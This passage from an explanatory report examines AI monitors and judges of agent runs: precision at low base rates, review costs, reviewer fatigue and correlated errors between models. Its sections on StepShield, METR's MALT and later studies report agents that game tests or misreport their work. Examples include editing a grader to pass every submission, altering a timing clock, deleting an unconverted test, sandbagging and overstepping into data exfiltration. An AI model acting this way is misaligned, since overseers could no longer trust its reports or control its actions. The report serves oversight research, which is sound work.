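The audit of the flags is convincing evidence that the judges' precision improved, despite some weaknesses. The fall from 2,086 to 72 does not by itself show that the judges became more accurate, because nobody had labelled the replies in advance and a judge that never flagged anything would have reduced the number to zero. In the audit, the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags but read all 88 new ones by hand. The rules may have discarded some real failures, which might partly explain why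 the confirmed total rose from 24 to 43 on the same replies. But even if they had discarded 100 real failures, the old precision would have been only about 3%.

Such an error would matter much more for recall. If the 4,002 old flags included 100 more real failures, the new judges may have stopped reporting most of them, and testing on the 570 severe cases would not show this. Those cases were too easy, because the old judges had already caught nearly all of them and the team had removed every borderline one. There were also only 12 to 79 cases per judge, and a judge that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true recall as low as 74%. The team had tuned the judges on the same 2,482 replies, so the judges may raise more false alarms on new ones.

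Requiring every run to agree could also hide moderate failures. If one run has a 90% chance of detecting a failure, five independent runs all detect it only 59% of the time. In practice, runs of the same model tend to give the same verdict, so fewer failures are missed this way, but repetition also removes fewer false alarms. With the criteria held fixed, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40% for three of the most important judges. If the false alarms had been random errors, two more runs would have removed almost all of them. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new criteria accounted for most of the overall reduction in false alarms.

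Five more judges, which checked whether a reply followed all the instructions in a conversation, never became precise enough to use. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test set. This seriously limits the method's use for monitoring agents, because a monitor mostly has to check whether an agent did what it was asked to do. MagicSchool now plans to build a separate judge for each of the most important instructions, which would again increase the number of checks.

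### Judging the findings on unaltered papers

Researchers can measure false findings directly by giving a reviewer work with no known faults and investigating everything it reports. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI systems that review scientific papers. Its results cover only papers, but the method would also suit agent runs.

The study used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Reviewers received unaltered copies as well as copies with planted errors, which were used to measure how many errors each reviewer caught. A real preprint may contain mistakes of its own, so a finding on an unaltered copy isn't necessarily false. To check the findings, a model first extracted each definite claim of an error from the reviews. A program then recalculated disputed numbers, and computer algebra tested disputed equations.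 For citations, two models compared the claim with the cited paper. Three models from different companies judged everything else using the full paper. These checks classed each finding as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

The table shows the share of findings on unaltered papers that this process judged false. The reviewers worked from a one-sentence request for a referee report, a 471-word checklist or full instructions of nearly 6,000 words. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could use tools.

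| Reviewer | Astrophysics: one sentence | Astrophysics: checklist | Astrophysics: full | Machine learning: one sentence | Machine learning: checklist | Machine learning: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

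The checklist raised the share of false findings for every reviewer in both fields, but it also helped them find more of the planted errors. On the astrophysics papers, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% of them with the checklist, up from 37%. The full instructions kept that gain and brought the share of false findings down to 5%. This may be because the checklist covered only what to look for, while the full instructions also covered how to check. But on the machine-learning papers, the full instructions were no better than the checklist for two of the four reviewers, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

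The share of findings that are false can rise even when a reviewer makes fewer mistakes. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false findings out of 131 (9%) with the one-sentence prompt and 9 out of 69 (13%) with the full instructions. The share rose because most of the findings removed by the full instructions were general comments, which are rarely wrong. An operator who pays people to check findings should look at both the number and the share of false findings.

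Claims about mathematics were the least reliable. The process classified 30% of them as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own reviewer, Skepthical, and found that only 2.8% of its findings in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were false. Those figures deserve some caution because they represent only about three and four false findings. The computer-algebra tool that checked the disputed equations was also Skepthical's own mathematics module, so Skepthical's mathematical findings had in effect already passed the same check.

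The three models that judged general comments often disagreed. Correlations between their verdicts ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when models judged whether a review had found a planted error. No person checked the verdicts on false findings. Many of the disagreements are probably about trivial or disputed faults, where there may be no right answer.

### What the remedies cost in missed failures

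Requiring a quotation for every finding takes little computation and works well against invented facts, because a program can search the record for the quoted words. One part of Skepthical discards a finding if its quotation does not appear in the paper. In the refund example, a search would show that $86 does not appear in the transcript. The rule does not remove true observations that the monitor wrongly calls faults, because the monitor can quote those accurately.

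The main drawback of requiring a monitor to quote each fault is that omissions leave nothing to quote. Under that rule, the monitor would discard the phantom refund. It could instead quote the agent's claim and list the searches that found no matching call. Results from Skepthical suggest how many errors an operator might miss by accepting only findings from specialised checks. In astrophysics, its full reviews identified 88 of the planted errors in citations, numbers and mathematics, but the specialised sections identified only 45 of them. In mathematics, the specialised sections identified seven out of 31. These counts are approximate because they come from a single pass by Claude.

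Reproducing a fault is stronger evidence than any argument about it. Agarwal used AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software. Ten agents, including an arbiter running on a more capable model, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by comparing how the software responded to altered ones. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses were identical, which showed that the flaw did not exist. Jin and Chen propose a similar check for code review, in which a program tests both the original code and the reviewer's proposed fix. If the original passes every test, the reported bug probably isn't there.

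A reproduction can be faulty. In another of Agarwal's projects, a test seemed to confirm a leak of secret information but was detecting its own calculation. Some real faults can't be reproduced, so a strict rule that requires reproduction would discard them. Rerunning an agent's task is weak evidence because the agent may behave differently the second time. If a refund is disputed, looking up the payment is better than rerunning the task.

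For each suspected flaw, Agarwal also assigned one agent to argue that it was real and at least two to try to show that it wasn't. Some of the opposing agents saw only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning could not influence them. Over seven projects, the process rejected about 135 of 171 suspected flaws (79%). In two projects that used the finished procedure, it rejected 25 of 30. These rejection rates don't measure accuracy, because a reviewer that rejected every suspected flaw would reach 100%.

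At least one of the rejections was wrong. The agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to search for a smaller trigger, found a 4.8-kilobyte one, and Agarwal overrode the rejection. The flaw was one of four from these projects that received an official identifier. The sample is tiny, but a process that initially rejects one in four of its best findings would have a recall problem. Agarwal did not measure recall, worked alone, and changed the procedure along the way, so nobody knows how much the refuting agents contributed. LumiMAS's alarm filter could also discard real failures.

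Narrowing the criteria is the most direct way to remove trivial findings, but it also causes monitors to miss moderate failures. At MagicSchool, the team rejected some softened criteria for student safety because they passed a reply that ignored a student's signs of crisis. The choice of model can have a similar effect. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) compared reviewers that checked programming tasks for problems.

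| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 62% |
| Two experienced people | 96% and 99% | 31% each |

GPT-5 raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly two-thirds of the problems. The people caught more problems than any model and raised fewer false alarms than two of the three models, so better judgement can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. The false-positive rates are rough because they probably rest on only 26 sound tasks, given that they are all multiples of 1/26.

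The prompt should also offer "no problem found" as an ordinary answer. This takes almost no effort, but it isn't enough on its own. All of Jin and Chen's prompts let the model answer that the code was correct, and GPT-4o still rejected a quarter or more of the correct solutions. MagicSchool also tells its judges to pass a reply when in doubt, although Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure the effect of this instruction separately. A monitor given that instruction will miss failures when the evidence is incomplete, unless it can also answer "could not check" and somebody reads those cases.

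## Setting the alarm threshold when failures are rare and reviewers few

If one run in a thousand fails, a monitor that wrongly flags one sound run in twenty will raise about fifty false alarms for every real failure. Better criteria can lower the false-positive rate, as they did at MagicSchool, but an operator still has to decide how suspicious a run must look before a person reviews it. The right threshold depends on how common failures are, how much harm a miss does and how many runs the reviewers can read.

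Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a share *p* of all runs are failures. The monitor correctly flags recall × *p* of all runs and wrongly flags false-positive rate × (1 − *p*). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

The rule is easier to use with odds, the number of failed runs per sound run. A flag multiplies the odds of failure by recall divided by the false-positive rate. If recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 10%, a flag multiplies the odds by nine. With one failed run for every 99 sound ones, a flagged run has odds of failure of 9 to 99, which is a precision of about 8%.

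### The same judge at three base rates

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on coding agents that overstepped their task in harmful ways, for example by sending secret data to an outside server or deleting a database. Language models wrote the runs in pairs, one in which the agent did the task faithfully and one in which it departed from the task at a known step. GPT-4.1-mini, judging the runs one step at a time, caught 95.4% of 108 harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 108 clean ones, so a flag from this judge multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by 17.

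The researchers also tested a guard that searches each step for 847 text patterns associated with security problems. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful runs and 77.8% of the clean ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by only 1.1. The table applies these rates to 10,000 runs.

| Base rate | Failures | Judge: failures caught | Judge: false alarms | Judge: precision | Pattern guard: precision |
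|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 810 | 773 | 515 | 60% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 554 | 15% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 559 | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Precision falls as failures become rarer because there are fewer to catch, while the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all the runs are sound in every row. The pattern guard's precision is close to the base rate in every row, so a reviewer would do almost as well by opening runs at random. Its recall also overstates how well it detects failures. On average it raised the alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so a harmful run often counted as caught when the guard had flagged harmless code.

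If 1% of runs are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of them needs a false-positive rate of about 1% for half of its alarms to be real. If 0.1% are harmful, it needs a rate of about 0.1%. One judge in the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini, came close to the first requirement, catching 88% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagging 0.9% of the clean ones. Its reported precision was 99% on a test set in which half the runs were harmful, but it would be about 50% if only 1% were.

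Felicia and colleagues chose the 8.1% base rate of the study's full test collection, but real rates vary. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. At a 2% base rate, the judge's precision would be 26%. About 10% of Advani's airline and shop runs were false successes, and at that rate the judge's precision would be 65%.

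The judge's own error rates are uncertain too. It flagged six of 108 clean runs, a false-positive rate of 5.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. At a base rate of 1%, that range puts precision between 8% and 27%. On a larger set of 639 harmful and 639 clean runs, the judge's recall fell to 62% and its false-positive rate rose to 36.4%, which would put precision under 2% at the same base rate. Felicia and colleagues think the clean runs in the larger set were artificially hard for the judge. That could explain the extra false alarms, but not the lower recall. The 60% figure is probably optimistic.

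### METR's labelled transcripts

Better estimates require realistic runs with reliable labels. METR (2025) built a data set for this purpose, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents, built on 21 models, working on software and research tasks.

The data set concentrates on two behaviours that can distort evaluation results, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the designers did not intend. In one run, an agent had to speed up a program that trains a model, and it submitted the original model as one it had trained. Reward hacking is close to a false success, because the agent scores as if it had done the work. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

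METR found the reward hacks by searching existing runs for suspicious scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", with some help from models. People then reviewed every case, which left only 103. METR found hardly any natural sandbagging, apart from 32 runs in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its work, and used another model to remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. This produced 1,505 runs.

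Reviewers also confirmed that 1,014 other runs were benign. The remaining 8,229 are presumably benign, but METR expects about 6% of them to be mislabeled. It tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs, which was sensible because nobody can measure a 5% false-positive rate against labels that are wrong 6% of the time.

METR chose 5% as its working false-positive rate because its researchers had time to check roughly that many during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. The monitors scored each transcript from 0 to 10 but rarely used the values in between, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from. Lowering the threshold does not catch a failure that scored 0. In one such case, an agent altered the clock that timed its program, but the monitor gave the run a 0 and described its optimisations as valid.

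### The same test with newer auditors

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test in October 2026. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano as auditors, as METR had, and added the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models refused to read the logs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 98% recall for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% on sandbagging.

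The improvement on reward hacking may not be due to newer models. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, and METR's best recall was 87%. Hall and Thompson changed METR's prompt as little as they could. A likely explanation is that they tested different cases, because METR released only 7,179 of the 10,919 transcripts. With so few reward hacks, a handful of hard ones can change the result by several points.

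Some of the hacks are also easy to spot. Every auditor recognised the hack in a run where OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work. The agent had written in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

A year of new models made almost no difference to the best result on sandbagging, which may be because the transcripts don't contain enough evidence. METR suspects that much sandbagging leaves no sign in an agent's output, and its monitors did worse on these cases when they could not read the agent's reasoning. The 80% recall was measured on cases where METR told one older model to underperform, and METR warns that these prompted examples are often obvious. Recall on natural cases could be much lower, but there are still too few of them to measure it.

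Hall and Thompson also added a second data set, of risky actions agents took for real users. Their main concern was the number of false alarms when auditors work at scale, and OpenTools puts this at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. That precision depends on how common bad runs are. If the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of sound runs and caught 80% to 98% of bad ones, a precision of 40% would imply that 3% to 4% of all runs were bad. In a fleet where only 0.5% were bad, the same auditors would raise 10 to 12 false alarms for every real catch.

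### Estimating how common a failure is

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where an organisation must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The first conclusion seems right, because if an auditor misses a fifth of the failures, the customers in those runs get no help. The second holds only if the operator corrects for the auditor's errors.

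Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs fail, and that the auditor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 failures and 495 sound runs, or 5.75% of the total. Someone who read the flag rate as the failure rate would overestimate it almost sixfold. The usual correction is

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In this example, the formula gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct if the auditor's false-positive rate is 5%. But if the operator believes it is 5% and it is actually 4%, the same 575 flags mean that 2.3% of runs fail, so the operator's estimate is less than half the true rate. When failures are rare, the formula needs a more precise false-positive rate than most test sets can provide.

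Reviewing a sample of the flags avoids this problem. If a person opens 100 of the 575 flagged runs, about 14 will be real failures. That suggests about 80 real failures among all the flags, and dividing by the recall of 80% gives 100 failures, or 1% of runs. Because of sampling error, the estimate could fall roughly between 0.6% and 1.6%. Even though six out of seven of the auditor's flags are wrong, reviewing 100 of them gives a much more precise estimate than opening 100 runs at random, where a person would expect to find only one failure.

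This method still requires knowing the auditor's recall. If we assume the auditor catches 80% of natural failures but it catches only 40%, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. Estimates of reward hacking are therefore more trustworthy than estimates of sandbagging, because people found the reward hacks in real runs.

If an operator only wants to know whether failures are becoming more common, the monitor's exact error rates matter less, provided they stay the same from month to month. These rates can change, as MagicSchool found when a vendor upgraded the model behind one of its judges.

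### What a miss costs and what a review costs

To correct individual failures, an operator has to decide which runs a person should open. Let *q* be the probability that a particular run failed, given its score. If nobody opens the run, the expected loss is *q* × the cost of a miss. If somebody opens it, the loss is the cost of the review, assuming that the reviewer always recognises a failure and can repair it. A review is therefore worthwhile when

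*q* > cost of a review / cost of a miss.

The harm counted for a miss should include only what a review can still prevent. A shop can pay a late refund, but a reviewer who reads the transcript afterwards can't bring back a deleted database. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the failures they open, the threshold rises by a quarter.

A monitor can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose a missed refund costs the shop $200 in bank fees and lost business, and a review costs $2 of an employee's time. It is then worth having a person review any run with more than a 1% chance of failure. When 0.1% of runs fail, StepShield's judge has a precision of 1.7%, so 98% of its alarms would be false. Each review would still prevent an average loss of $3.35, which is more than the $2 it costs.

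The rule applies to the least suspicious run in the queue, which is less likely to be a real failure than the average flagged run. In Advani's results, about 31% of flags were real when the classifier flagged 20% of runs, but only about 12% of the flags added by going from 10% to 20% were real. Those extra reviews are worth doing if missing a failure is at least eight times as bad as doing a review. An operator who looked only at the 31% would accept them if a miss were a little over three times as bad.

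The best monitor also depends on these costs. The next table applies the StepShield rates to 10,000 runs, assuming a base rate of 1% and a cost of $200 per miss. It includes the study's combined system, in which the pattern guard handles high-confidence steps and the judge handles the rest.

| Monitor | Failures missed | Runs to review | Total cost at $2 a review | Total cost at $10 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
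| None | 100 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Pattern guard | 14 | 7,788 | $18,400 | $80,700 |
| Pattern guard, then judge | 24 | 4,472 | $13,800 | $49,500 |
| Judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 5 | 650 | $2,200 | $7,400 |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 12 | 177 | $2,800 | $4,200 |

GPT-4.1-mini is the better judge when a review costs $2, because it misses fewer failures. Above about $3 a review, o4-mini is better, because it wastes less of the reviewers' time. At $10 a review, the pattern guard costs four times as much as having no monitor.

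The combined system costs far more than it saves. Felicia and colleagues report that it avoids about 74% of the calls to the judge. At their price of 30 cents per thousand steps, and with about 13 steps per run, this saves roughly $28 on 10,000 runs. But it adds more than $11,000 in costs from reviews and missed failures, even at $2 a review, because the pattern guard could raise alarms on its own and most of them were wrong.

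Longer investigations can make the monitor itself expensive. Hall and Thompson note that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use investigating the Hugging Face incident, which involved about 1,300 transcripts. That is around $300 per transcript, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The calculation should include this cost, since a shop would not spend $300 to check a $120 refund.

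### More alarms than people can open

The cost rule assumes that the operator can always buy another review, but reviewers' time often runs out first. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI's monitor covers around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, while people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from a layered monitoring system. Operators can extend automated reading to more runs much faster than they can hire people to check the results.

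When a monitor flags more runs than people can open, and they pick from the queue at random, the number of failures they find is

failures found = reviews × precision.

Recall no longer matters once the judge flags more runs than reviewers can check. Suppose a team has 10,000 runs a day, 1% of which fail, and time to review 60. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, 650 runs are flagged and the reviewers find about nine failures. With o4-mini, which has lower recall, 177 runs are flagged and they find about 30. However, this advantage depends on a false-positive rate estimated from only 108 clean runs, one of which o4-mini flagged. If its true rate were 5%, which is still compatible with that result, reviewers would find about as many failures with either judge.

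Operators should raise the threshold until reviewers have time to check every flagged run, or rank the flagged runs and have reviewers work from the top. The ranking should multiply the probability of failure by its cost. A $500 refund with a 10% chance of failure has an expected loss of $50, so it should come before a $20 refund with a 50% chance, where the expected loss is $10. A monitor that gives every suspicious run a score of 10 does not help rank them, and METR's monitors behaved much like that.

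When the queue is full, reviewing one run means leaving another unreviewed, so the cost of a review is the loss that the other review would have prevented. In the shop, a review that takes $2 of an employee's time may displace one that would have saved $50, so a threshold based only on wages will be too low.

### Reviewers who tire

More alerts may also make each review worse. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the simulation, a coding agent proposes actions, such as deleting files or publishing code, and a guard either allows each one or sends it to a person for approval. Turan wrote 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model scored the risk of the unclear actions from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the rest.

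The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every review, until it reaches 20%. For review number *n*,

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Turan then varied the guard's threshold and counted how many of the 83 actions that needed approval or blocking got through because either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed them.

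| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops about 48 dangerous actions at the best setting. When the guard sends everything, the reviewer stops only 36, because the extra alerts push dangerous actions further back in the queue, where the reviewer pays less attention.

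Under the same assumptions, suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 opens 25 flagged runs, ten of which are failures, and catches all ten. The operator then lowers the threshold, which adds 40 runs, including two failures, mixed in at random with the first 25. The reviewer's reliability now averages about 75% over the 65 runs, so they catch about nine of the 12 failures. The monitor's recall has risen, but the organisation corrects fewer failures.

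The order of the queue makes a large difference. If the reviewer opens the original 25 runs first and the extra 40 afterwards, the expected number of failures caught rises to about 11. Reviewers can usually arrange this when they check completed runs, but not when they approve actions before they take effect, because those actions arrive in the order the agents propose them. A strict threshold therefore matters more for approvals.

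No people took part in the simulation. Turan chose the shape and speed of the decline in attention, and says the result follows from those choices. Security teams know from experience that too many alerts wear analysts down, but that does not show whether attention fades after 25 reviews or 250, or whether it falls as low as 20%. The numbers in the table are therefore not a sound basis for staffing decisions, and Turan proposes a study with real reviewers to measure the curve.

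Two-thirds of the actions are also dangerous, unlike in a normal fleet, and Turan sets the penalty for allowing an action that the guard should have blocked at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. A guard that minimises penalties without considering reviewer fatigue was therefore almost bound to send nearly everything to the reviewer, and it did. The labels are debatable too. When Turan asked a language model to label the actions as three different reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. The base rate of dangerous actions, and with it the precision of any alarm, therefore depends partly on which reviewer's labels are used.

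The main conclusion, that extra alerts can do harm, does not depend on the fatigue curve. Suppose the reviewer never tires but has time for only 25 reviews. With the original queue of 25 runs, the reviewer catches all ten failures. With the longer queue of 65, a reviewer who picks 25 runs at random catches between four and five on average. Limited time and an unsorted queue are enough to cause this drop, and both are common.

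When failures are rare, finding none is weak evidence that a check is useless. If a fault affects one run in 10,000, a check that reads 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of never encountering it. Removing a check that has raised no alarms, true or false, also doesn't shorten the reviewers' queue. Overloaded teams will still want to remove such checks, and according to Help Net Security, this is one of the ways monitoring gradually weakens through decisions that each seem sensible.

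## When the monitor shares the weaknesses of the agents it watches

When people have no time to read more runs, adding a second AI model seems like an easy way to catch what the agent or the first monitor missed. This works only if the monitor has evidence the agent lacked or ignored, makes different mistakes from the agent, and gets its report to someone who can act on it.

The value of fresh evidence is easiest to see in programming. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents never saw the results. On average, the ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often.

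Five models also reviewed finished code without knowing who had written it. They were right about whether the code worked in 53% of cases, barely better than a coin toss. These were probably hard cases, since agents tend to submit work only after their own tests pass, which removes the obvious mistakes. But the five included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so old models don't explain the poor result.

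After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it make one repair. With this outside feedback, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke some tests that had passed before. Agents fixed a quarter to a half of their mistakes when the message named the failing test, and a tenth to a third when it didn't.

An agent's own account of its work adds much less. *CURA* (2026) found that simple measures of behaviour, such as how often an agent repeated an action or how much text it produced, predicted failure better than the agent's report. A monitor that reads only the transcript may still judge the work better than the agent does, because it can compare the request with the result. But it can't learn from the transcript what the agent's tools never returned.

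### What correlation does to a second opinion

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that the monitors always miss the same failures. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

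| Correlation | Failures that both miss | Combined recall | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 92.8% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 can arise even if the monitors don't think alike. Suppose that 100 out of 900 failures leave no trace in the transcript, like the rejected kettle refund, and that each monitor independently misses a tenth of the other 800. Each monitor then misses 180 failures, or 20%. Both miss the 100 invisible ones and about 8 of the rest, or 12% of the total. A third, equally good transcript reader would catch about 7 more failures. Adding more readers would never reveal the 100 invisible ones, but a single check of the payment records might.

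Correlation also limits the extra false alarms from a second monitor, because the two monitors tend to be wrong about the same sound runs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are failures, and each monitor catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 sound runs (5%). If a flag from either monitor sends a run to review, and the correlation is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms, the second monitor adds 8 caught failures and about 235 false alarms. If the monitors were independent, it would add 16 and about 470. In both cases, reviewers check about 29 more sound runs for each extra failure they find.

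An agent and its monitor can make the same mistake. If one model does both jobs and misreads a returns policy, it may grant a wrong refund as the agent and then approve it as the monitor. The monitor's recall on other models' failures would then overstate its recall on failures by the agents it watches.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Measured correlations are high, including between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information:

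effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. However many judges an operator adds at that correlation, the number can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). On a second data set, the best single model was right more often than the majority vote (84.2% compared with 77.7%). Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

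Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, and the models called sentences contradictory more readily than people did. This shared tendency counts as a correlated error even when the model's answer is defensible. However, Kohli found a similar number of effective votes (2.0) on a test where judges chose the better of two responses.

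*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on that second kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent. At the measured correlation, both would be wrong on nearly 5%, so the second judge would correct only about 40% of the first one's errors.

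Mistakes in the benchmark's own labels could inflate this figure, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. If two judges are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, but 3% of the labels are wrong, each judge will seem to be about 92% accurate and their errors will seem to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels matter little, so the check offers limited reassurance about the strongest models.

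Choosing a monitor from another company seems to help only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. That baseline is low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers two to seven percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

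Correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run). Mixing the two groups raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but did not reliably produce better verdicts. A judge can make different mistakes from the others simply because it makes more of them. On one data set, the mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On another, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the leading models 68.0%.

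Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that shared difficulty is another cause. All ten models failed the same 16% of chains on the first attempt, about 45 out of 280. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains that all ten failed would have been less than one. The models were doing the tasks rather than monitoring other agents, but a task that every agent fails is probably also hard to review.

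People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. The human range comes from other studies with different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it is still a reason to save some human review time for runs that every monitor has passed.

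### When a different reviewer helps

Low correlation is useful only if the second reviewer is also good. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one of these reviews plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the model that wrote the work.

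The comparison is suggestive at best because the data have problems, which Song acknowledges. The Claude reviews survive only as transcriptions, without the raw output, and Song excluded one run because a script contained most of its findings word for word.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewers could change the code as well as criticise it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working solutions broken |
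|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 made Claude's code worse, and it improved its own code almost as much as Claude did. This suggests that a difference between models was not the main source of improvement. If it were, both mixed pairs should have done well. An operator choosing a monitor should therefore consider how well it reviews this kind of work before considering who made it.

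A second monitor that uses a different method may add more than one that uses a different model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a statistical monitor and a Gemini judge missed different classes of failure in the same set of real runs. Similarly, the detector in LumiMAS was better at catching invented facts, while its judge was better at catching false information in a database. A rule that looks up each refund in the payment system probably differs even more from a judge, because it uses different evidence as well as a different method.

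### Whether models go easy on their own work

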